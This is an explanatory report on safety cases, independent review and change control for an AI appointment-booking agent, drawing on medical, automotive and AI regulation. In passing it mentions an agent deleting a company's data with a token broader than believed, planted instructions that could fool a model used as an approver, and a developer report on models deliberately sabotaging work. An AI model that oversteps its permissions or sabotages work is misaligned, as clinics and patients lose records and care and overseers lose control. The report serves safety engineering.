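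The FDA asks in the paper whether agents need extra evaluation because they act over several steps, use outside tools and leave fewer openings for human review. It proposes no separate framework for them, as the law firm Covington points out in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The paper also does not specify how much evidence each combination of independence and severity would require. Covington expects formal policy could take months or years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later.

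The FDA had received more than 500 comments with competing advice by the time RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, summarized the response in its article *GenAI*. Part of the dispute is over who should be accountable for the device. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing health care providers want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for safety and performance, because the makers are best placed to evaluate their own tools.

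Business groups worry more about how the rules would apply. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes as an aid to risk management but opposes using them as a new classification system. It asks for objective criteria and worked examples, and warns that sharp boundaries would lead makers to design around the category instead of the risk. It also rejects general "competency" and calls for tests of the particular tasks a device will perform. That objection has force because a model's score on one set of questions is a much weaker guide to its other abilities than an exam result is to a doctor's.

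As of September 2026, the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices that use AI but none that use generative AI, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive. A few generative tools, including ones that draft radiology reports, have "breakthrough" status, which speeds up the FDA's review but doesn't permit sales. Others are in a pilot program that exempts them from authorization while they collect data. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer, told MedTech Dive that many companies are sticking to administrative tools until the FDA clarifies what it requires, since "no one really wants to be the guinea pig". The clinic-booking agent is an administrative tool.

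### Putting the safety function in a guard

Engineers have long had to make safe systems out of parts they can't certify. The software that plans a factory robot's movements may be too complicated to verify, so the factory puts a light curtain around the robot. When a person breaks one of the curtain's beams, a simple circuit cuts the power, whatever the planning software is doing. The factory certifies only the curtain and the circuit.

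IEC 61508 allows an uncertified control system if the safety system is separate from it and independent of it. The maker cannot claim that the uncertified system has a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about one failure in 11 years. The booking agent's 300 tests without a failure are far too few to support even that rate, so the guard has to provide nearly all of the safety.

The more often the agent sends harmful deletions, the more reliable the guard must be. Suppose the company will tolerate an average of one lost dialysis session in ten years. If the agent sends a harmful deletion in 1 task out of 10,000, the guard may miss only one of the 365 sent in that time. If the rate is 1 in 100, the guard may miss only one of 36,500. By the rule of three, the company would need about 1,100 tests of the guard without a failure in the first case and about 110,000 in the second. The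 release gate is therefore still useful for limiting how often the guard has to act.

For the booking agent, four guards would cover most of the deletions found in the hazard analysis:

| Guard | What it prevents | What makes it independent | How it can still fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted credentials | Deleting storage, backups or whole tables | The database and cloud provider enforce the limits, and the agent can't change them | Somebody leaves a more powerful key within the agent's reach |
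| Delayed deletion | Permanent loss before the delay runs out | Only an engineer can shorten the delay | Nobody notices in time |
| Separately held backups | Losing every copy at once | Another account holds them, with its own keys | The restore takes too long, or the copy is out of date |
| Human approval | Large or unusual deletions | Ordinary code lists what would disappear, so the approver needn't trust the agent's summary | The approver stops reading |

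A 48-hour recovery window like the one Railway later added would have saved PocketOS's data. But a dialysis patient due tomorrow morning would still be missing from the clinic's list if a deleted appointment disappeared from the calendar at once, even if it could be recovered for 48 hours. The company could instead keep the appointment visible, marked for removal, until the 48 hours are up. The clinic couldn't give the slot to anyone else until then, which would be a nuisance for routine cancellations, so the company might delay removal only for recurring treatment and bulk deletions.

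Human approval becomes less reliable the more it is used. If the rules send 5% of 1,000 daily tasks to a person, that person gets 50 requests a day. If one task in 10,000 involves a harmful deletion, the person sees about 500 requests for each one that should be refused. Few people would still be reading the requests closely by then. Approval works better when other guards have already made approval requests rare.

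Independence can be lost by accident. The backups may be in a separate account that opens with the same administrator password. The company may use a second language model to approve deletions, but planted instructions that work on the agent could also work on that model. If a coding agent maintains the guard's rules, one mistaken edit could remove the protection from every task.

A guard also needs a safe state to fall back on. Refusing a deletion is usually safe because the records stay as they were. But when a dialysis machine breaks down and the agent fails to move the day's sessions to another unit, the guard has no command to refuse. A deadline alarm could alert the staff, who would then have to move the sessions themselves. The car that didn't stop when told to has the same problem, so its guard would need to brake by itself.

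Some harmful commands look exactly like correct ones. If a clinic asks the agent to cancel Maria Silva's session and the agent cancels another Maria Silva's instead, the command is small, permitted and well formed. The database has no record of which patient the clinic meant. A text message asking the patient to confirm would catch many such errors, but only if she reads it before the session.

The approach works worst when the agent's words themselves cause the harm. If a patient asks whether she may skip Thursday's dialysis because she feels well, and the agent says yes, it has changed no record and used no dangerous permission. Ordinary code can check a date or an address in a message against the database, but it can't check whether medical advice is sound. The company could limit the agent to approved templates and pass every medical question to a nurse, but then the agent would no longer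 answer medical questions. The maker of a device whose whole purpose is to give advice can't do that, so it has to produce evidence about the model itself, which the FDA's competency assessment is meant to supply.

### One guard or three layers?

In a May 2026 position paper, *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues argue that no single guard can be enough because the information needed to judge an action arrives at different times. Before the agent acts, a check can compare its plan with the user's request and the rules. Checking whether the plan suits current conditions requires observing the environment. Some dangers appear only while the action is under way.

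The paper's example is a care robot that must visit three rooms, bring water if needed and not disturb anyone who is resting. The first layer rejects a plan that schedules a visit during rest hours. The second finds that one room is closed for a clinical procedure and blocks that visit. The third controls the robot's movements as it drives. Each layer has a contract that guarantees a certain result with a certain probability if certain assumptions hold, and that guarantee becomes the next layer's assumption.

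The booking agent fits this scheme fairly well. The first layer would check that the clinic is allowed to request the clean-up. The second would check that the appointments have moved before the agent deletes the old record, which a filter that reads only the request can't check. The third would pause the clean-up if it had removed too many appointments.

Bensalem and colleagues combine the layers with the chain rule of probability:

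P(safe) = P(first holds) × P(second holds, given the first) × P(third holds, given the first two)

If each layer's guarantee holds for 99% of tasks, all of them hold together for about 97%. The total is lower than any single figure because each layer guards against something the others can't detect, so they don't back each other up. At 1,000 tasks a day, some guarantee would fail in about 30. Layers supported only by 300 clean tests each would therefore be a poor basis for a safety claim. The scheme becomes useful when some layers are simple enough to verify by ordinary means, as a database rule is.

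The claim that three layers are strictly necessary is weaker than it sounds, because a single database procedure could check the clinic's authority, the current appointments and the running count of deletions. Bensalem and colleagues would reply that such a procedure contains the three stages inside one component. That may be right, but the requirement is then about which information a guard must use and when, and a company could meet it without building three separate systems.

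Bensalem and colleagues also cite AgentSafetyBench, a test in which none of 16 agents scored above 60% for safety. The agents scored much lower on their actions (30.4%) than on the content of what they wrote (68.4%). Bensalem and colleagues say these results are consistent with their argument but don't prove it. Rules that software enforces at run time can clearly help. AgentSpec, one such system they cite, prevented unsafe actions in over 90% of its cases with coding agents.

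The first layer, which judges meaning, would have to catch bad advice to a dialysis patient. Bensalem and colleagues list the automatic translation of informal intentions and policies into checkable rules as an open problem. Until someone solves it, that layer will probably need a language model or a person as the judge.

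## What is a safety case, and who checks it?

Guards protect the clinics only if they work, cover every route to the records and can't be tampered with by the agent. The 300-scenario gate tests none of these conditions. In a safety case, the booking company would state openly that the guards meet them, give evidence for each claim and argue that the claims together show the agent is safe enough for a particular use. Someone else would then look for faults in the argument.

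### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

*LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the database refuses to delete a patient record with future appointments". Evidence is something a reviewer can inspect, such as a test log or the record of a restore drill. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Smaller claims support larger ones, so the case forms a tree with one overall claim at the top and evidence at the bottom.

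Context sets the conditions under which a claim should hold. For the booking agent, the context would include its exact version, its permissions, the clinics it serves and how many tasks it handles a day. A test log that supports a claim about twenty dermatology clinics may be poor evidence for the same claim about a dialysis unit.

A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. A rebutting defeater is an argument against the claim itself. An undercutting defeater leaves open whether the claim is true but weakens the support for it, for example by showing that a test measured the wrong thing.

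Engineers often draw the tree in Goal Structuring Notation, with rectangles for claims, parallelograms for arguments and circles for evidence. A hollow diamond under a claim means the authors haven't finished supporting it. These gaps are easier to miss in prose, especially because safety cases are usually long. Yu and colleagues mention an air traffic control system whose safety case may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents.

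### A small case for the booking agent

Suppose the company writes a safety case for version 41 of its agent. The context is that version with its present prompt, tools and permissions, doing 1,000 tasks a day for a named list of clinics, some of them dialysis units. The top claim is that in this context the agent causes an average of no more than one missed treatment in ten years, which is the most the company tolerates.

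The argument divides up the ways this could happen. A deletion makes a patient miss treatment only if the agent sends a harmful command, the command gets through the guard or around it, and nobody restores the appointment in time. Other failures involve no deletion at all. The case therefore needs five smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What the gate contributes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent sends a harmful deletion in at most 1% of tasks | 300 realistic scenarios with no failure | Supports the claim at 95% confidence |
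| 2. The guard lets through at most one harmful deletion in 36,500 | A review of the guard's code and about 110,000 clean tests of it | Nothing |
| 3. The agent has no route to the records or backups that avoids the guard | A search for keys on the company's machines and a trial of what each key permits | Nothing |
| 4. Staff can restore missing appointments before the patients are due | Timed drills with a real backup | Nothing |
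| 5. The agent almost never causes missed treatment in other ways, such as failing to move sessions when a machine breaks down | Tests of a deadline alarm and of the staff's response to it | Far too little: the 1% limit allows ten failures a day |

The figure in claim 2 depends on claim 1, because at a 1% rate the agent would send 36,500 harmful deletions in ten years. If the gate result were better, the company could use a less reliable guard. Claim 4 adds a safety margin, since the calculation does not account for restored appointments.

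Even if the company proved the first four claims, the top claim would still fail because no guard supports claim 5. The company could honestly narrow the top claim to harm from deletions, but the case would then not cover the patient whose session nobody moved. A reviewer should therefore compare the top claim with the list of losses before looking at any evidence.

The support for claim 1 can also be challenged. If the live logs showed 20 harmful deletions in the last 1,000 tasks, they would rebut the claim, because 2% is more than 1%. If a developer had rewritten the prompt until all 300 scenarios passed, that would undercut the argument. The company could respond by testing the agent on 300 new scenarios. If it had no response, it should record the defeater as open in the safety case, and a manager would have to decide whether to ship anyway. This decision is much like a waiver, except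 that the doubt stays recorded against the claim it weakens.

An incomplete safety case can still be useful. Feakins and colleagues built one for spoken driving commands and found gaps on both branches, which showed what evidence a car maker would still have to produce. At PocketOS, claim 3 would have required someone to write down the belief that the token could manage only web domains. A reviewer might then have asked what evidence the company had for it.

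### The UN rules for automated driving

On June 24, 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for vehicles that drive themselves. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) explains that the forum voted twice on identical rules because two treaties with different members govern vehicle standards. Under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which does not provide for countries to accept each other's approvals. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the 1958 version of the rules binds the countries that apply it, while the 1998 version is a template that each country may turn into national law.

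The binding version has not yet taken effect. In a notice dated July 30, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months to object to what will become UN Regulation No. 185. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it will enter into force at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an earlier date, about a month after the vote, but the treaty procedure takes longer than that.

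A co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The manufacturer must argue, with evidence from simulation, track tests and road trials, that its system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human.

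The authority examines the results as well as the manufacturer's safety management system, which is its processes for finding and controlling risks from development until the vehicles leave service. It also checks whether the simulations are credible. For the booking company, the equivalent would be an outsider checking whether a sandbox with a few hundred invented patients behaves enough like the live database to support claim 1.

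Groups representing car makers and buyers have both criticized the lack of fixed thresholds. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* notes that the draft set general duties, such as not causing a collision, without numerical performance requirements. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents US car makers, objects that nobody has defined the careful human driver in measurable terms. It also says that manufacturers must cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations without knowing how many scenarios are enough. Consumer Reports (2026) agrees that the comparison with a human needs objective criteria. Without them, two competent authorities could reach different decisions on the same case, a problem that a numerical gate at least avoids.

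The United States has not decided whether to adopt the rules. A country that finds it can't incorporate a global regulation must explain why in writing, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency. In July, the agency opened a year-long consultation on new voluntary guidance, and GlobalAutoRegs lists the safety case among the guidance's possible chapters.

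American developers can already follow UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous products that the standards body UL first published in 2020. It requires a safety case and an independent assessment but sets no pass mark for driving. Much of the text lists hazards and common mistakes, called prompts, and the developer must address each one or explain why it doesn't apply. The prompts help because a reviewer checking a tree of claims can easily overlook a missing branch.

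### Infusion pumps and England's health service

Medical regulators turned to safety cases after repeated failures of infusion pumps, which deliver drugs to patients at a set rate. From 2005 to 2009, the FDA received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving the pumps, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls. Many of the problems came from software and confusing controls. The agency's *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014) recommends that a maker seeking clearance submit a safety assurance case, with claims, arguments and evidence, to show that it has dealt with the hazards. The guidance isn't binding, but a maker who doesn't follow it has to convince the reviewers another way.

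England has had a broader requirement since 2009. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* describes two standards for health IT. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the hospital, surgery or other organisation that uses the product. Each must keep a hazard log, write a safety case and appoint a clinical safety officer who is a registered clinician.

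The booking service would probably need a safety case if it sold to NHS clinics. Device law doesn't cover appointment-scheduling software, but these standards cover health IT more widely, and a lost booking can delay care. Having two cases also makes sense for this product because Claim 4 needs evidence from both the company and the dialysis unit using it. The unit can't inspect the agent, and the company knows how its guard works but not the unit's morning routine or how quickly staff there would notice a missing patient.

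The health service already applies the standards to generative AI. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* (2025), which reached its third version in July 2026, covers tools that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical notes. In the second version, NHS England told organisations to complete their own safety case, hazard log and monitoring plan, and to make sure the supplier had completed the manufacturer's part. The hazards it named included missing or incorrect information and user instructions that push the product beyond its intended purpose. Clinicians must approve the output before anyone acts on it, a safeguard that the booking agent lacks for most of its tasks.

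Checking is the weak point because the scribing suppliers on NHS England's registry certify themselves, and NHS England makes only preliminary checks that their paperwork is complete. The wider review of the two standards included 11 focus groups in 2025, and NHS England reports that all of them wanted the standards to stay mandatory. The groups also found that the standards neglect AI and modern development methods, and that the existing ways of enforcing them are inadequate. The current versions date from 2018, and a public consultation on replacing them ran until September 11, 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*.

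NHS bodies currently only have to "have regard to" the two standards. Parliament has created a stronger duty to comply and extended it to IT suppliers from February 2026, so a future revision of the standards could bind the booking company directly.

### What AI developers publish

Some developers of the most capable models now write documents in this style about catastrophic risks. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls for a safety case review before the company releases a model that has reached one of the framework's critical capability levels. Anthropic publishes risk reports, and its *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) argued that there was a very low but not negligible risk of its models deliberately undermining people's work in ways that could lead to catastrophe. The report set out the claims behind this conclusion and the weaknesses Anthropic saw in them. METR, a non-profit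 that evaluates AI models, published a review of the report.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four kinds of argument that such a model is safe. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause the harm, that controls around it would prevent the harm, or that it can be trusted even though it could do harm. The fourth kind, for much more powerful systems, relies on people deferring to AI advisers that have proved credible.

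The booking company can't use the first argument, inability, because it gave the agent the power to delete appointments. Claims 2 and 3 are arguments about control, and the gate supports an argument about trust. Developers of general models have often relied on inability, since a model that fails every test of a dangerous skill needs few other safeguards. That argument stops working as models improve, and developers then need the kinds of evidence the booking company already needs.

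### The Nimrod's safety case

On September 2, 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely leaked onto a hot air duct. The aircraft had a safety case, which the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed for the Ministry of Defence in the two years before the accident.

*The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), an official inquiry, examined the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft. The Nimrod had flown for more than thirty years, and the people responsible for the case assumed from the start that it was safe. Producing the case became a matter of completing documents. The case rated a fuel leak in the relevant area as improbable, although the fleet's own records showed dozens of fuel leaks a year. It also left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified, which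 BAE Systems did not disclose when it presented the work to its customer as finished. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the sign-off without having read the reports.

Leveson, who co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show that a system is safe will fall into confirmation bias. They will look for supporting evidence, give it too much weight and explain away contrary evidence. Leveson argues that engineers should instead try to show how the system could be unsafe, as they do in a hazard analysis. She also points out that there is very little empirical evidence that safety cases work better than other forms of regulation.

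The booking company would face the same temptation. Its engineers have a release date, the agent has run for months without a disaster, and 300 green check marks seem to show that it is safe. An engineer who gives in to that temptation will list the check marks as evidence for claim 1 and describe the guard in reassuring terms. A language model could also draft the whole case in a few minutes and fill in every box, which would make a paper exercise easier than ever.

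### Replies to the criticism

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but call them "risk cases", to focus attention on what could go wrong. He also asked for them to be short and written by people who know and operate the system. The Nimrod's engineers had a list of open hazards that a careful reader could have found, but it protected nobody because the responsible people didn't read it. His proposal therefore depends on a better reviewer as much as on a better document.

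Other defenders change the method so that whoever writes the safety case must record doubts. In *Eliminative Argumentation* (2015), Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein propose that confidence in a claim should grow only as engineers identify and eliminate reasons to doubt it, which they call defeaters. One test that rules out a serious doubt then adds much more confidence than ten more clean runs of a scenario nobody doubted. Goal Structuring Notation now has an extension that lets a reviewer challenge any part of the diagram and mark it as defeated. This brings the method close to what Leveson asks for, because engineers can enter every unsafe control action from a hazard analysis into the case as a defeater.

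Authors may still choose defeaters they can easily answer. Adversarial review addresses this by having people who gain nothing from a release look for defeaters. For the booking agent, a reviewer could get a week and a copy of the production environment to try to make the agent lose one appointment by any means. A lost appointment would rebut the case. If the reviewer couldn't cause one, that would be stronger evidence for the case than the author's own list of answered doubts.

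Recording doubts in a safety case also creates legal risk. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation worries that lawyers in American lawsuits could obtain safety cases and use the manufacturer's own analysis as an admission, and it asks for protection against this. The concern is self-interested but real, because an engineer who expects an open defeater to be read aloud in court has a reason not to write it down.

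Review also takes skill and time. Yu and colleagues describe reviewers who have to find the argument in hundreds of pages, know the system less well than its developers do, and end up commenting on the presentation. To test language models as reviewers, the researchers turned established review criteria into formal rules and gave these to GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. All four found some real problems, and DeepSeek-R1 did best, but the models also reported problems that didn't exist and made comments too general to act on. Yu and colleagues conclude that human reviewers are still necessary. Much stronger models have since replaced these four, so the error rates have probably fallen. A company that relied on a model reviewer would still have to measure how often it misses a planted flaw, as with any model grader.

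There is little evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents. The best-known example followed the 1988 explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea, which killed 167 people. Britain then required a safety case for every offshore installation, and serious oil and gas leaks became less frequent over the following decades. But Britain also reorganised its regulator and operators replaced equipment, so the decline can't be credited to safety cases alone. *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, 2017), a study for NASA, relied largely on practitioners' accounts of the benefits. Practitioners are well placed to judge whether a safety case helped them find a gap, but not how many accidents would have happened without it.

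The main reason to write a safety case for an agent is therefore that it shows which claims have evidence. Making the table of five claims required no new tests, and it shows that the company's one piece of evidence supports only one of them. It doesn't prove that a company with such a table would lose fewer appointments.

### How independent is the reviewer?

QinetiQ was a separate company in a role described as independent, and it still failed. Independence removes some reasons to approve a bad product, but it doesn't make a checker diligent or knowledgeable. The safety standards therefore treat independence as a minimum requirement, with stricter rules as the possible harm increases.

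ISO 26262 has four grades of independence for reviews, from I0 to I3. At I0 and I1, somebody other than the author does the review, though at I0 the review is recommended rather than required. At I2, the reviewer must also come from another team and report to a different direct superior. At I3, the reviewer must be independent of the responsible department in management, resources and authority over the release. The assessment of the finished system's functional safety needs I0 at ASIL B, I2 at ASIL C and I3 at ASIL D. The review of the hazard analysis needs I3 whatever the rating. This is sensible, because a team that rated its own hazards too low would also lower the independence required for every later review.

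IEC 61508 requires the assessor to be an independent person, department or organisation. For design and software, an independent person is enough at SIL 1, while SIL 4 requires an independent organisation. At SIL 2 and SIL 3, the standard allows a choice between two adjacent degrees of independence, and the stricter one is more suitable if the design is new, complex or unlike the developers' previous work. All three conditions apply to an agent. Small companies would struggle to provide this independence, since a team of eight engineers has no second department.

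An ASIL D assessor can work for the car maker, and the UN rules have reopened the argument over whether that is independent enough. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation points out that the draft required an independent review of the safety case without specifying whether the reviewer must come from outside. It wants to allow internal reviewers with enough organisational separation, because outside reviewers are scarce and would see trade secrets. It also doubts that any country's authorities have the technical capacity to assess such cases in depth. Consumer Reports fears that the safety case will become "a documentation exercise" if the manufacturer alone decides whether its argument is good enough.

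Both concerns are reasonable. An internal reviewer is more likely than an external one to know where the spare keys are, but less likely to report them. At the booking company, a contractor who doesn't report to the head of engineering could find the keys and report them if the contract gave access to the machines and the right to present findings to the board.

| Check | Who decides | Who pays | What the product team can change |
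|---|---|---|---|
| Severity gate | A script that the team maintains | The company | The threshold, the labels and the tests, unless somebody outside the team must approve the edit |
| ISO 26262 at ASIL D | An assessor outside the responsible department | The car maker | The product and the evidence |
| IEC 61508 at SIL 4 | A separate organisation | The maker | The product and the evidence |
| EU notified body | A body that a member state has designated | The manufacturer | The product and the evidence |
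| FDA clearance or approval | Government reviewers | Taxpayers and the industry, through fees | The product and the evidence |

A notified body depends on fees from the companies it judges, and it may see only what they show it. In 2010, French inspectors found that the company PIP had been filling breast implants with industrial silicone, although the notified body TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's quality system for years. PIP had known when the auditors were coming. EU law now requires notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. FDA reviewers have no commercial tie to the maker, but they also rely mostly on tests the maker ran.

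The last column shows the main difference from a gate. A car maker that fails an assessment has to improve the brakes or the evidence, while a software team can pass by editing one line of the gate's settings. The company could easily remove this difference by letting only someone outside the product team approve changes to the threshold, the severity labels and the list of waivers. That person would roughly correspond to an independent person under IEC 61508 if they understood the changes and could refuse them without being penalized.

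### Certificates for agents

A company that wants an outside check on its agent can pay to be certified under AIUC-1, a standard written for agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also arranges insurance for agents, launched it in 2025. The standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. An accredited auditor checks whether the company has the required controls, and outside testers attack the agent and repeat their tests at least every three months. Some tests cover tool calls, where the booking agent could do the most damage.

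ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for how an organisation manages AI. An auditor checks whether the company has assigned responsibilities, whether it assesses the risks and effects of its AI systems, and whether it corrects the problems it finds. Certificates normally last three years, with a smaller audit every year. They cover the management system, so they don't show that any particular agent is safe. The UN driving rules similarly require audited safety management, but they also require a safety case, which ISO/IEC 42001 does not.

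An AIUC-1 audit could add evidence for claims 1 and 2, and perhaps 3 if the testers were free to look for keys. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit could show that the company has a process for reviewing permissions, and a good auditor might ask for proof that somebody used it. The company could earn either certificate without stating how many missed treatments it tolerates or arguing that its evidence supports that number. In both schemes, the company being audited is the customer, so the seller of the certificate has a reason to keep its business. An insurer that must pay for failures also has a reason to want strict tests.

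### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a provider puts a high-risk AI system on the market. The provider has to show that it manages risks, documents the system, keeps logs and allows for human oversight, and that the system is suitably accurate and robust. For most uses on the Act's list of high-risk applications, such as recruitment and credit scoring, the provider carries out the assessment itself and signs a declaration. An outside assessor, called a notified body, has to assess some biometric systems, as well as AI in products that already need a notified body under their own laws, including many medical devices.

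These duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the first date to December 2, 2027 and the second to August 2, 2028.

The list includes triage of emergency patients but not ordinary appointment booking, so the agent could become a high-risk system if the company let it decide which emergency patient a doctor sees first. Even then, the company would assess its own system, and the assessment would be better documented than a gate's but no more independent. Unlike the gate, the Act lets authorities demand the documents afterwards and fine a company whose declaration was wrong.

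### Embedded assessors

Outsiders have recently gained much closer access to the companies that build the underlying models. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. It can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

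OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The AI companies' assessors have access comparable to a bank examiner's, but they lack an examiner's authority. A bank examiner works for a regulator with legal powers, and the bank can't end the arrangement. The AI companies invited their assessors, agreed the terms and could withdraw the invitation, and the assessors can't stop a release.

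Outside reviewers' main power is to publish what they find. In a November 2026 review, METR found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. But this power is limited. When METR published its own estimate of the speed-up that month, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Readers can see that a qualified outsider disagreed with the company, but they can't see enough of the evidence to check who is right.

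The booking company could cite such reports as evidence on claim 1, for example on whether the model it rents tends to ignore restrictions. The assessors don't examine the products that other companies build on the model, so they won't see the booking service's database rules, stray keys or restore drills. The company has to find its own reviewer for claims 2 to 5.

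## How may a certified product change after release?

Approval normally applies to one defined version, so a reviewer who accepts the safety case for version 41 of the booking agent has not judged version 42, which may ship a week later. Within that week, the company may edit the prompt and add a tool, and its provider may release a new model. According to the US Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same in use. The agency generally requires another submission for later changes that need its review.

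### Impact analysis and retesting

Under IEC 62304, someone must approve a formal request for each change before developers make it. The device maker analyzes how the change would affect the released product and the systems connected to it. For safety-related software, the maker must also determine whether the change could cause harm in a new way or interfere with an existing safeguard. Developers then repeat any checks the change has invalidated and run regression tests to see whether existing functions still work.

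ISO 26262 similarly requires engineers to record the reason for a change, list the parts and documents it affects, and assess its possible effect on safety before authorized people accept or reject it. The standard also covers calibration data, the numbers that tune a program without altering its code. A prompt also changes what an agent does while leaving the code alone, so it would be a mistake to skip the analysis because no code changed.

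Impact analysis saves work in ordinary software. An engineer can often show that a change to the invoice page can't affect the code that deletes appointments, and so skip the tests for that code. But a new sentence in the prompt could affect any of the agent's tasks, so the booking company has to rerun the whole test suite after every prompt edit.

### Updates to approved vehicles

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) has covered vehicle software updates since January 22, 2021. Zastrow (2021), in slides for the car maker Stellantis, says it is meant to ensure that a vehicle's software complies, and continues to comply, with its type approval. The manufacturer must have a software update management system, a set of processes for recording, checking and delivering updates. The manufacturer must also assess whether each update affects the existing approval or requires an extension. itemis points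 out that this includes updates a workshop installs by cable.

The manufacturer defines an identifier called an RXSWIN to connect the software to the approval. The testing company UL Solutions says it represents the software configuration that matters for type approval. The manufacturer must be able to show at any time which software versions it covers. According to a document listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, the amended regulation requires a separate identifier for each approval assessed during an update, unless the manufacturer plans no software updates for that system.

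The booking company needs an identifier of this kind for the whole combination of model, prompt, tools, permissions and guard settings. If "version 41" refers only to the code, two agents with different prompts could have the same number, and the safety case might apply to only one of them.

UL Solutions adds that a vehicle must be able to return to its previous state if an update fails or stops halfway. This protects the driver when an installation fails, but not when an update installs correctly and causes the vehicle to brake too late.

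### The FDA's change control plan

The FDA can approve some changes to a device before the maker makes them. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan with the device, and the FDA reviews both. Later changes that follow the plan need no new submission. The plan is the closest regulated equivalent to an automated release gate, because the maker sets the tests and pass marks in advance and may release a change that passes.

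FDA proposed the predetermined change control plan in 2019, and Congress later wrote it into law. In the webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), FDA staff stress that the plan is optional and meant only for changes that would otherwise need a new submission. The current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, explain how the maker will develop, test and release them, and assess their impact. The December 2024 version covers these parts in detail.

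The description of modifications should contain a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. For example, "retrain on new scans from the same type of scanner to reduce false alarms" could qualify, but "improve the model" would be too vague. For each change, the maker says whether software or a person will apply it, whether every device will get the same update, and how often the maker will release updates. All changes must stay within the device's intended use.

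The modification protocol has four components:

| Component | What the maker explains |
|---|---|
| Data management | Where new data come from, who decides the right answers, and how test data stay out of developers' reach |
| Retraining | Which parts of the model may change, and what triggers retraining |
| Performance evaluation | The measurements, statistical tests and acceptance criteria |
| Update procedures | How users learn of the change, how the maker monitors the device, and whether it can return to an earlier version |

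In the performance evaluation, the maker compares the new version with both the original device and the latest modified one. Comparing with the original prevents the gradual decline in performance that a regression rule can allow.

The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their cumulative effect. Suppose one prompt edit tells the booking agent to remove duplicates without asking, and another makes it list all of a patient's recurring sessions under one title. Each edit could pass its tests alone, but together they might lead the agent to mistake a month of dialysis sessions for duplicates and delete them.

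The plan doesn't establish whether an automated grader is good enough to apply the criteria. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the guidance sets no validation thresholds for model graders. The paper proposes that the manufacturer also document an independent clinical evaluation when a grader has selected a change.

### Changes that miss a criterion or fall outside the plan

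If a change misses its acceptance criteria, the maker records the failure and doesn't release the change. The maker may repeat the test only if an investigation finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. Presumably, this allows a repeat after a test server crashes but not after an unlucky result.

The FDA gives hypothetical examples of changes that fall outside a plan. In one, a plan lets the maker of a patient monitor retrain its model to reduce false alarms, provided that the monitor still detects nearly as many emergencies. The retrained model turns out to predict emergencies before they begin. Although this is an improvement, the maker needs a new submission to market it because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. In another example, the maker of ventilator software makes a change that the plan allows, but needs a new submission because it has to judge the results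 by a different reference standard.

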